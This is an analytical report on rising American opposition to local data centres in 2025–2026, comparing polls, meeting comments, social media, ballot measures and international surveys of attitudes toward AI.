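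Defenders of the AI explanation could reply that opinion of AI didn't need to change, because people who already disliked AI may only recently have realised that they could act on that feeling by opposing a data centre. Garimella suggests something similar, writing that ordinary people now control things that technology companies need, such as land and permits.

If that caused the rise, opposition should have grown most among the people most hostile to AI. It didn't:

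| | Expect AI to harm the country, June–July | Oppose a local data centre, February–March | Oppose a local data centre, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI in the past month | 54% | 53% | 64% |
| Used it up to a few times | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Used it many times or almost every day | 29% | 48% | 60% |
| Ages 18–29 | 47% | 58% | 70% |
| Ages 65 and over | 30% | 41% | 57% |

Opposition to data centres rose by 11 points among people who had not used AI in the past month and by 12 among heavy users, who are about half as likely to expect harm from AI. It rose most, by 16 points, among people aged 65 and over, the age group least hostile to AI. Each group's change could be off by 10 points or more, so the ranking of groups is unreliable, but nothing in it suggests that hostility to AI drove the increase.

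Heavy users' views also suggest that opposition to data centres is not just opposition to AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), people who use AI more think better of its effect on the country, even after allowing for party, age, sex, education, income, race and religion. Yet they oppose data centres almost as often as people who never use AI.

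Heavy users and non-users of AI disagree less about its effect on the environment than about its overall effect. In the summer, 46% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected AI to harm environmental protection, a gap of 8 points, compared with 25 points on its overall effect. Among adults under 30, 67% expected environmental harm and 70% opposed a local data centre. Opposition to data centres therefore seems to follow beliefs about resources more closely than overall opinions of AI.

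### Do people mind the companies' other buildings?

Masley, who worries about dangerous AI himself, argues that commentators project their own grievances onto the backlash. If Americans opposed data centres to punish technology companies, he writes, they should dislike the companies about as much and oppose their other buildings too. But only 5% of people strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta is 22%, though more people like its Facebook than dislike it. Amazon's warehouses, the most obvious target for anyone who wants to limit the company's power, are among the most popular large buildings.

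This is a good argument against the idea that people are striking back at particular companies, but a weaker one against the idea that they are reacting to AI, because people can like Amazon's deliveries and dislike its AI. One simple reason warehouses are popular, according to the University of Virginia's experiment, is that people expect them to bring jobs.

Two of Masley's own comparisons suggest that AI is part of the reason for the opposition. Opposition to a chip factory was 11 points higher than to a traditional factory, and an AI data centre was clearly less popular than a traditional one. He suggests that people may dislike AI, or may correctly assume that the largest new data centres are for AI and use the most resources. But the traditional data centre was also much less popular than other kinds of building, which AI alone doesn't explain.

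He also notes that Pew's measure of worry about AI has been flat for years while opinion of data centres has fallen sharply. But that measure misses the rise in hostility since the middle of 2025, so the argument is weaker for that period than it looks. Annenberg's repeated interviews are better evidence for the same argument in 2026.

Masley attributes the backlash to years of news coverage of water and energy use, some of it wrong. One widely repeated claim is that data centres raised electricity bills by 267%, but Masley says the figure referred to a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. He admits that his conclusion is convenient for him and that he "could be getting this one pretty wrong". He also withdrew an argument based on the Rainey Center's test of statements about water after a reader pointed out that the results were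 misleading.

### How much of the opposition depends on AI

Four polls allow a rough estimate of the share of opposition that would disappear if AI were not involved.

| Survey, 2026 | Comparison | Share of opposition tied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April | 55% opposed with AI in the question, 51% without | 7% |
| Gallup, April | Opponents who mentioned AI in their own words | 14–27% |
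| ITIF, August | 33% opposed for AI training, 24–26% for banking or government data | 21–27% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 57% opposed without AI rules, 38% with them | 33% |

Change Research's figure is probably too low, because people who read the version without AI could still have had AI in mind. The AI Policy Institute's is probably too high, for the reasons given above. The evidence therefore suggests that people dislike the building itself, and that AI gives them a substantial extra reason to dislike it.

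Americans nevertheless no longer see data centres as ordinary industrial projects. In Ansolabehere's survey of November 2025, 40% supported a local data centre and 32% opposed one, for net support of +8. Net support for a petrochemical plant was −29. Nine months later, ITIF's poll found net support of −20 for a local data centre, closer to the earlier figure for a petrochemical plant than to the one for a data centre. In the ITIF poll, 28% again took neither side.

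The change was less sudden than these two polls suggest. MultiState's *Data Centers Confront Local Opposition Across America* (2025) reports that a Heatmap poll had already found data centres less popular than gas plants, wind farms, battery storage and nuclear plants. Ansolabehere's list included none of these, and adding a nuclear plant might have made data centres look less ordinary.

It is harder to tell whether AI became a bigger reason for opposition over the year. The AI wording made less difference in Change Research's April poll than the AI purpose did in ITIF's August poll, but the two pollsters compared AI with different things. In Caltech's December 2025 survey, Clark and Halsey found that people who used AI at least moderately often were 20% more supportive of a local data centre, whereas Annenberg found hardly any difference in opposition by the summer. This suggests that AI's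 influence may have shrunk, but Caltech told its respondents that the data centre would train AI and Annenberg's question did not mention AI, so the wording could also explain the difference between the surveys.

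## Do the loudest opponents speak for the majority?

People who speak against data centres at public meetings agree with most Americans, but they make the majority look far larger than it is. A few polls find the public evenly divided, and if those are right, the speakers do not represent a majority. Most of the loud opposition is to the buildings rather than to AI. Only about a fifth of the comments in the largest collection from local meetings mention AI.

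### Who turns up to speak

Before data centres became controversial, the political scientists Einstein, Palmer and Glick studied public meetings about building projects in *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). Massachusetts law requires towns to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston take this to include the name and address of everyone who speaks. The researchers collected the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns between 2015 and 2017, and recorded every comment on proposals to build more than one home. They looked for the speakers in the state's voter file, which lists each voter's age, sex, party and voting record, and found 2,580 of the 3,123.

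Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used software to transcribe recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities, covering every subject discussed, and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year.

| | Boston area: speakers | Boston area: other voters | California: speakers | California: other voters |
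|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59 | 51 | 53 | 48 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| Homeowners | 78% (one town) | 61% (one town) | 74% | 70% |
| White, non-Hispanic | | | 62% | 46% |
| Share of past elections voted in | 50% | 27% | | |

In both places, speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. The voter file doesn't record who owns a home, so Einstein and colleagues checked property deeds for the 85 speakers in one town, Arlington. Speakers in the Boston area had also lived at their addresses longer. Party made no difference there, but in California speakers were somewhat more likely than other voters to be Democrats.

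The Boston speakers differed from the public more in their opinions than in their ages. Of the comments on new housing, 63% opposed the project and 15% supported it. Yet in 2010, 56% of voters in the same towns voted to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. In Cambridge, 80% of voters backed the law, but only 40% of the comments at meetings supported new housing. The comparison is imperfect, because a person can support a housing law and still object to a particular block of flats.

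Age didn't predict which side a speaker took, and sex barely did. Einstein and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how costs and benefits are distributed. The costs of a new building, such as traffic and shade, fall on a few people nearby who know they will bear them. The benefits are spread thinly, and some go to people who don't yet live in the town.

The same reasoning applies to data centres. A household that expects to hear cooling fans at night has a good reason to spend an evening at a council meeting, while a household that expects a slightly lower tax bill does not. The age and sex of speakers probably matter less. In most polls, women and young adults are more opposed to data centres than other people, and both groups speak less often at meetings. If speakers differed from other residents only in age and sex, they would be a little less opposed to data centres than the public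 is.

### Thirteen to one

In early November 2026, Prophecy Gov, an AI start-up in San Francisco, published a collection of 10,202 comments on data centres that people had made at local government meetings in 48 states that year. According to *America on Data Centers*, the American Sentiment website that presents the comments, 90.5% opposed data centres, 7% were in favour and 2.5% only asked questions. At 73% of the meetings, nobody spoke in favour. The website carries a caveat that public comments "don't always match America's true sentiment".

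The 90% figure suggests odds of 9 to 1, but that treats people who asked questions as supporters. Among people who took a side, opponents outnumbered supporters by 9,232 to 718, or about 13 to 1. In Gallup's March poll the odds were 71 to 27, or about 2.6 to 1. A simple formula connects the two:

odds among speakers = odds in the public × (opponents' rate of speaking ÷ supporters' rate of speaking)

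If Gallup's poll reflects public opinion, opponents were about five times as likely as supporters to speak (13 ÷ 2.6). They were already a majority of the public, and their greater willingness to speak meant they made up nearly all of the speakers.

The answer changes if the public is evenly divided. In Milltown Partners' May poll, 34% said they would oppose a data centre near home and 38% said they would support one. The table shows what each poll implies for a hypothetical town where 10,000 adults have taken a side and 140 of them speak at meetings, 130 against and 10 in favour.

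| | If Gallup is right | If Milltown Partners is right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents in the town | 7,240 | 4,720 |
| Supporters in the town | 2,760 | 5,280 |
| Opponents who speak | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Supporters who speak | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| How much likelier opponents are to speak | 5 times | 14 times |

The meetings are identical in both columns, but the speakers in the second column represent a minority. Even a lopsided count of comments therefore can't show which side has the majority.

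The housing study offers a rough check. In the Boston area, supporters of the housing law outnumbered opponents 56 to 44, but at meetings opponents of new housing outnumbered supporters 63 to 15. This implies that opponents were about 5.5 times as likely as supporters to speak, which is close to the five implied by Gallup's poll and far from the 14 implied by Milltown's. If the same ratio holds for data centres, about 70% of people who take a side are opposed, which is what most polls since March have found. Data centres could provoke people more than flats do, so the agreement may be partly luck.

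Milltown's result was also unusual for its date, since other polls that spring found far more opponents than supporters. The public had been roughly evenly split a year earlier, when Heatmap's first survey found 43% of voters in favour of a data centre near their home and 42% against, according to Gizmodo. Anyone who judged opinion by angry meetings in 2025 could easily have concluded that nearly everyone was opposed, when only about half the public was.

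Strength of feeling explains much of the remaining gap between meetings and polls. In Gallup's poll, people strongly opposed outnumbered people strongly in favour by 48 to 7, or about 7 to 1. In Heatmap's August survey, more than 60% were strongly opposed, and TechRadar reports that 4% would strongly support a data centre in their area, a ratio of at least 15 to 1. The ratio of opponents to supporters among speakers at meetings lies between these two, which is about what we would expect if only people with strong views spoke.

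Comments at meetings also don't show the partisan gap found in polls. In polls, Democrats are 14 to about 20 points more opposed to data centres than Republicans are. But among meeting comments that took a side, 93% were opposed in heavily Republican counties and 92% in heavily Democratic ones. A few of the comments came from people with a professional interest. Of the 183 comments from self-described union workers, 79% were in favour, and these made up about a fifth of all supportive comments. Of the 6,832 from self-described residents, 97% were opposed.

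### Officials hear a different argument from the one they make

At local government meetings, elected officials talk about data centres much more favourably than the public does. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched nearly 150,000 meeting transcripts and found 1,707 that discussed data centres. They split those discussions into blocks of ten sentences and had a language model label each block's speaker and tone. In discussions where only officials spoke, positive remarks exceeded negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points. Where the public did most of the talking, negative remarks exceeded positive ones by about 60 points.

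The model's tone labels matched the researchers' only 76% of the time, but most of the errors involved neutral remarks, which the researchers excluded. A bigger problem is that the public turns up in large numbers only when a project is controversial. Officials might also sound less positive if they were discussing the same projects.

GatherGov, a company that analyses local government meetings, found a similar divide. *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026) examined 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centres between March and May 2026. Among public commenters, 77% of mentions were negative, compared with 24% among officials, whose mentions were 66% neutral.

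Whether officials or speakers are closer to the public again depends on the poll. Net support was −44 in Gallup's poll, much nearer to the −60 of the mostly public meetings than to the officials' +25. In ITIF's August poll, which offered a neutral answer, it was −20, about equally far from both. These comparisons are loose because they set shares of remarks against shares of people.

### Reddit and Facebook

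Posts on Reddit are far less one-sided than comments at meetings. *The Infrastructure Divide* used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres, most of them from 2025 and January 2026. It classed 246 as against, 96 as in favour and 456 as taking no position. Posts against outnumbered posts in favour by about 2.6 to 1, the same ratio as in Gallup's poll. The match is probably a coincidence, because POLITICO's poll still found more supporters than opponents in January, when the collection of posts ended.

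The researchers' rules may have overstated the opposition. They counted any post reporting that a town had rejected a data centre as against data centres, even if its author expressed no opinion. The label "in favour" was also unreliable. When the researchers read the 96 favourable posts for common themes, they kept only 12, and several of those were by investors discussing shares.

Opponents' posts about data centres drew 43,946 comments, about 8.5 times the 5,154 on supporters' posts. Opponents' posts were more numerous and also drew over three times as many comments each, on average. People who comment on a post don't necessarily agree with it. One of the busiest threads explained why data centres use water for cooling.

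Reddit posts against data centres got more attention than favourable ones, but the share of votes that were upvotes was about the same for both. Each post mostly reaches people who chose to join a particular forum, though, so an investor's post may do well because other investors read it.

The posts that drew the most attention were also not typical of the opposition. Their most popular phrases came from three news stories, including one about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause. Water and electricity were the most common subject of opposing posts, at 43% of the total, but none of the most popular phrases came from those posts. Someone who read only the top posts would think opponents care more about politics and less about resources than they do.

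Membership of Facebook groups shows how many people will take a small step against data centres. A May 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, put membership of groups opposed to data centres at about 360,000, roughly four times the figure in December. The count comes from organisations that campaign against data centres, and it may count people more than once if they belong to several groups.

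Even at face value, 360,000 members is about one American adult in 740. If 48% of adults are strongly opposed, as Gallup found, fewer than one in 350 of those opponents has joined. Like the signatures on tech employees' petitions, the total is only a minimum count of opponents. Its growth is more informative. Membership quadrupled in about the same months when polls recorded the fastest rise in opposition, so the groups probably grew along with opinion.

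### Organised, paid or misled

Defenders of the industry often attribute the opposition to activists who organise it, wealthy donors who pay for it, or misinformation. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Much of the opposition at meetings is organised. Adhikari wrote that the volume of public comment "is not spontaneous". Some groups are national, such as Honor the Earth, whose Tulsa chapter has repeatedly opposed a Meta project. Others exist to fight one data centre, such as Stop The Hermantown Data Center in Minnesota, which appeared at least seven times in three months. Fortune (2026) reported in January that communities were learning from each other's disputes. Supporters organise too, and in Hermantown trade unions came to the hearings to argue for the jobs.

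Being organised helps to explain why opponents are so much more likely to speak. But a group that brings 50 residents to a council meeting can't change the answers of people whom Gallup picks at random.

The claim about money comes from the American Energy Institute, an advocacy group, which alleged in April that foreign billionaires had given more than $39 million to the movement against data centres. Its chief executive, Jason Isaac, said the opposition was not "organic or purely local", according to The Center Square's *Poll*. The article doesn't identify the recipients or the period covered. A grant to a national environmental group may also pay for work on other subjects, and if the money was spread over several years, less would have been available each year.

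$39 million is about 15 cents per American adult, even if all of it went to campaigns against data centres. It could pay for organisers, lawyers and leaflets, which would make opponents louder, but it is much less likely to have created a majority. In a June poll of 2,585 registered voters, reported in the same article, 54% said data centres were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said building more was important for national security and competition with China.

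The industry has spent more on its own side. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that Meta spent over $6 million late in 2025 on advertisements in eight states and Washington, D.C., about what data centres do for local economies. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterm elections to help fight the backlash. That is at least five times the sum that the American Energy Institute alleged, though some of the money presumably concerned AI regulation more than data centres.

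Despite this spending, opposition in Heatmap's polls rose from 51% in February to 75% in August. It might have risen faster without the advertisements, but if companies with this much money couldn't win a majority, it is hard to believe that their opponents won theirs by spending far less.

The industry's loudest supporters don't represent the public either. The Wall Street Journal described a survey, conducted with researchers from Stanford and Berkeley, in which 77% of tech founders wanted the United States to push ahead with AI at full speed. Only about half of Republicans and three in ten Democrats agreed.

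The claim about misinformation has the best evidence behind it. The journalist Brad Polumbo, in *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (Washington Examiner, 2026), blames opposition to data centres on "propaganda" and alarmist media coverage. He cites Heatmap's finding that Americans are now more willing to accept a coal power plant near their homes than a data centre, and argues that only badly misinformed people could hold that preference. Chris Lehane of OpenAI makes a milder version of the argument, blaming "doomers", lingering anger at social media companies and negative news coverage.

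Adhikari traced how one story changed from meeting to meeting. In March 2026 Amazon, one of 17 defendants, agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle a lawsuit over polluted groundwater in Morrow County, Oregon, without admitting guilt. The state had identified the pollution in 1990, about two decades before Amazon built its first data centre there. A speaker in Kansas stated as fact that the pollution had caused rare cancers and miscarriages, which no official study has established. A speaker at a Michigan legislative committee blamed Amazon for a 46% increase in rare cancers, a figure that appears nowhere in the reporting. In Hermiston, a town next to Morrow County, councillors were calmly discussing what fees to charge.

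Errors like these weaken the opponents' case, but they don't make opponents less representative. The misinformation claim is relevant to whether opinion would change if people knew more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Test messages about water recycling made voters say they were more supportive of data centres, yet people who have heard a lot about them are more negative than people who have heard a little.

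### Stopped projects

Opponents have had an effect, whatever their numbers. Bove reports that Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition delayed or blocked in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 48, worth $156 billion, in all of 2025. The average value fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so either opponents have begun to fight smaller projects or Data Center Watch has become better at finding small ones.

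Heatmap counted a record 20 projects cancelled because of local opposition in the same quarter. If the two counts are comparable, most of the 75 "delayed or blocked" projects were only delayed. The 75 were also about one in twenty of the roughly 1,500 data centres that developers were planning in February. A project that meets local opposition has roughly a 50% chance of cancellation, according to Spotlight PA (2026). But people probably fight hardest against projects with other weaknesses, such as a poor site, so opposition may not have caused every cancellation.

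Opponents can block a project without the support of most residents, because they only need to persuade, frighten or outlast a handful of officials. How often they succeed also depends on the law. According to Caltech, Texans and Michiganders support a statewide ban on data centres at similar rates, but 12 counties in Michigan have a ban and only one in Texas does. Texas counties have little power over land use, which probably explains much of the difference. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, has since announced a statewide moratorium on data centres until regulators can audit every project.

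A few opponents have used violence. In April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data centre, and left a "NO DATA CENTERS" note. Such attacks get more attention than petitions, but they don't show what other opponents think.

### What a local vote can prove

Elections are better evidence of majority opinion than public meetings, because voting takes less effort than making a speech and each person counts once. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre a week earlier. Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, voted directly on whether to ban data centres. Pluribus News reported that the ban led by 72 points in early returns, or about 86% to 14%.

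On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they chose the more restrictive side in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require reviews of several kinds of development. Another count, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, lists 42 wins for opponents out of 42. The two counts may differ over which measures were about data centres.

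The measures varied widely in strength. Voters approved five full bans and 12 partial ones, and some of the other measures were only advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, where Defiance, Sunbury and two other cities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power.

When few people vote, a landslide can come from a small part of the town. The share of all eligible voters who certainly took the opponents' side is

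turnout × opponents' share of the vote

The median result in November was 77% for the opponents. The table applies that result to different levels of turnout, and the last column gives the share of non-voters who would also have to be opposed for opponents to be a majority of all eligible voters.

| Turnout | Certainly on the opponents' side | Non-voters who must agree to make a majority |
|---|---|---|
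| 20% | 15% | 43% |
| 50% | 39% | 23% |
| 65% | 50% | none |

A vote with 20% turnout is weak evidence by itself, because opposition among non-voters could well be below 43%. In POLITICO's July poll, 41% of all adults were opposed. A vote with 50% turnout, about what recent midterm elections have drawn, is far stronger evidence. For opponents to be a minority overall, non-voters would have to be much friendlier to data centres than almost any group in recent polls. Even among Trump voters in POLITICO's poll, 33% were opposed. The November measures are therefore good evidence of majority opposition in the places that voted, and better evidence than a spring local election, which usually draws fewer people.

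Local votes are weaker evidence of opinion in places that haven't voted. Most measures reach the ballot because residents gather signatures or a council is under pressure, so the places that vote tend to be those where opposition is already strong. In Ohio, however, opinion in the towns that voted seems to have been close to opinion elsewhere in the state. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and opponents typically won 77% of the vote in November.

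The Festus election is harder to interpret than a ballot measure because voters chose between candidates, and some may have objected more to how the council reached its decision than to the data centre. Complaints about process are common. In the comments that American Sentiment collected, 33% complained of a lack of transparency, nearly as many as the 36% who mentioned water. In Hermantown, residents said the city had quietly changed its zoning rules and hidden that the project belonged to Google.

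Races for higher office are even harder to interpret. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres a central part of his campaign and calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". But Democrats did well across the country in November, and voters may have supported Brown for many other reasons. In Wisconsin, all seven prominent Democrats who ran for governor wanted more regulation of data centres or a moratorium, so their primary couldn't show how many votes a candidate gained by opposing them.

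### Strong views, low priority

Intensity is how strongly a person holds an opinion, and salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A person can be firmly against a data centre and still vote for a senator based on the candidates' views on prices or immigration. Polls about data centres mostly measure intensity, and opponents are far ahead of supporters on that measure.

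In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that AI had gained importance faster over the previous year than any other of the 39 political issues that Blue Rose Research tracks. It still ranked behind the economy, immigration and foreign policy, among others. Local governments have also discussed data centres more often. Rauh and colleagues found that data centres had come up in nearly 10% of local meetings since March 2026, compared with less than 1% in early 2023. Discussion of casinos and drug treatment clinics, which neighbours also tend to oppose, stayed about flat.

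The low priority voters give the issue helps to explain why opponents easily win local ballot measures but have an unclear effect on other elections. A ballot measure covers only data centres, so the vote of someone who thinks about them once a year counts as much as a campaigner's. In a race between candidates, voters weigh data centres against everything else they care about. Even those who put AI first may have no obvious candidate, since 49% of adults trust neither party to handle it.

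Voters can also care about data centres because of an issue they already rank highly. In Milltown's survey, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centres, while about half were concerned about the local environment. America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for action on climate change, found that Americans know their costs are rising and want politicians to act. A candidate who blames data centres for electricity prices is campaigning on the cost of living, so winning votes that way reveals little about how much voters care about AI.

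## Is hostility to AI stronger in the United States than in other countries?

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, but Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks worry about as much. In a 15-country survey, Americans were also the least supportive of new data centres, though support in western Europe was only a few points higher. International pollsters mostly ask about worry and other feelings, so they measure hostility only loosely.

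### The United States among 25 countries

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement over AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 34% were more concerned than excited in the median country. The United States and Italy had the highest share, at 50% each. The table shows ten of the countries, and its last two columns are calculated from Pew's figures.

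| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | More concerned, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 51% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% | 51% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% | 49% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 51% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 4% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 40% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 29% |
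| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 16% |

Concerned people outnumbered excited people in every country surveyed except South Korea and Israel. The top five countries are within three points of each other, and interviewers reached about 1,200 people in each country outside the United States, so the order of those five could easily be due to chance.

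India's overall figure understates concern about AI because a quarter of its respondents gave no answer. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with 47% of Americans. Indians who did answer were still about half as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned.

Americans stand out less on questions about particular uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme. In the United States, 68% worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years, compared with an average of 60%. Finland was near the bottom at 43% and the Philippines near the top at 82%. Americans were also more uncomfortable than average about riding in a driverless car, but close to average on surgery by a robot. These comparisons are rough,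 because the interviews took place at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, with the American ones in 2024.

### Two surveys with opposite headlines

Pew repeated its international survey in 2026, this time in 37 countries. It found that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

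Five days later, Gallup published a survey that seems to contradict Pew's. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

Gallup's and Pew's results probably differ because the two pollsters treat mixed feelings differently. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Gallup first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but many refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup settled on separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. That participant could say yes to both, but would probably fall in Pew's middle group, which held 42% of people in the median country in 2025.

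Gallup and Pew agree on where worry is most common. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. A country's place in the ranking is therefore more reliable than any claim about whether the world as a whole likes AI.

Other surveys show a similar regional pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous. Public First asked over 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI's effect on society, which comes closer to measuring hostility. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, and Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians the most positive, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

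### Are richer countries more worried?

Averaging across countries in Pew's 2025 figures, 36% of people were mainly concerned about AI in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones. Among people who gave an answer, the gap shrinks to 2 points. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* uses Pew's figures to argue that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic, but they support this only weakly.

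Almost all of the difference between rich and middle-income countries comes from four rich English-speaking countries, the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, where the average was 46%. The average in the other 12 rich countries was 33%, about the same as in the middle-income group. People in Germany, Japan, Israel and South Korea, all rich countries, are fairly calm, while people in Brazil, which is much poorer, are as worried as Americans. In the International Social Survey Programme, people in the Philippines, a middle-income country in a region with a reputation for optimism, were the most worried on all three questions.

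The link with income may have strengthened since. In 2026, Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

People's expectations for the economy may matter more to their views of AI than its present size. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), excitement about AI seemed higher in countries with a better economic outlook, perhaps because people who expect to become better off see new technology as part of the improvement. But fast-growing countries also tend to have younger populations, and Ipsos' comparison doesn't separate the effects of age and economic outlook.

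### The people an online survey can reach

Some of the optimism in poorer countries comes from the way pollsters find respondents there. For Google and Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries. In the United States it used KnowledgePanel, a probability sample. Everywhere else it used online panels and river sampling, which recruits people through links on websites they are visiting. In Nigeria or India such a sample leaves out everyone who is offline and reaches a connected minority, mostly educated city dwellers, while the American sample represents the whole population.

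How often respondents use the internet can greatly affect where a country ranks. In Pew's survey, 20% of Greeks who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those who were online less often. A poll that reached only the first group would have placed Greece among the least worried countries instead of the most worried.

The same problem may explain why surveys disagree about where people know more about AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. Pew found that the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was higher in countries with higher income per person, with a correlation of 0.81 (where 0 means no relationship and 1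 a perfect one). Two-thirds of Gillespie's respondents used AI regularly, while in Pew's median country only a third had heard a lot about it.

The pollsters disagree most clearly about Latin America. Ipsos, which runs most of its AI surveys online, finds the region relatively optimistic. Pew interviewed people in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico face to face and found more worry than the median in all three countries. The two pollsters also asked different questions, so the interview method may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

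Sampling can't fully explain the low concern in some countries, since Pew's interviewers also found it in India, Nigeria and Turkey. They found no unusual excitement there, however. On average, 16% of people were mainly excited in both the rich and the middle-income countries. The enthusiasm that online surveys report in poorer countries seems to be largely limited to people who are online.

### Trust, age and news coverage

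People worry less about AI where they trust their government to regulate it. In 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their country to do so effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between this trust and concern about AI is about −0.5, meaning that higher trust goes with lower concern. A rough test of whether a correlation could be chance is

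smallest convincing correlation = 2 ÷ √(number of countries)

With 25 countries, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the link with trust is significant. But it depends heavily on India and Greece, the two extremes. Without them, the correlation weakens to about −0.35, which could be due to chance.

Trust in government also explains only a small part of the American result. A straight line fitted to the 25 countries predicts that about 38% of people would be mainly concerned in a country where 44% trust the government on AI, as in the United States. The actual American figure is 12 points higher. Australians and Canadians are nearly as worried as Americans even though almost two-thirds of them trust their governments on AI, and the Japanese are calm even though only 41% trust theirs.

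In 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their government to regulate it, but it is unclear which comes first. Trust in regulation may make people more excited, or those who are excited about AI may trust their government more because they see less risk to regulate.

Younger populations do not fully explain why Mexico and South Africa are less worried about AI than the United States. Older people worry more in most countries, and 43% of Mexicans aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 35% of Mexicans overall. But even among older Mexicans, the share was lower than among Americans of all ages. The same was true of older South Africans, 35% of whom were mainly concerned.

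Testing whether news coverage makes some publics more fearful is harder, because researchers would need to measure both the tone of coverage and opinion in many countries, with a good sample of each. CARMA, a company that measures media coverage, analysed 6,006 articles from 45 countries and surveyed 19 publics in 2026. That is about 130 articles per country. Most of the surveys had 300 respondents, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

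Hearing news about AI doesn't seem to frighten people by itself. In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The tone of the news may still matter, since Koreans and Americans may be reading very different stories.

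### Data centres abroad

Public First's 15-country survey, which the Financial Times reported in June 2026, also asked about building more data centres. Support was 26% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed, compared with 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, according to TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*. Roughly a third of people in the United Kingdom, Germany and France were in favour, or about 30% according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*.

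Public First's slides for a think-tank event, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), call the American opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". Judging by support, that is an exaggeration. Support for data centres is 4 to 7 points lower in the United States than in the three European countries, and with about 1,200 people surveyed per country, chance alone could produce a gap of 4 points. The gap in opposition could be larger, because people who don't support data centres may be either opposed or undecided. American opposition rose fastest in the spring of 2026, and opposition in other countries could rise later.

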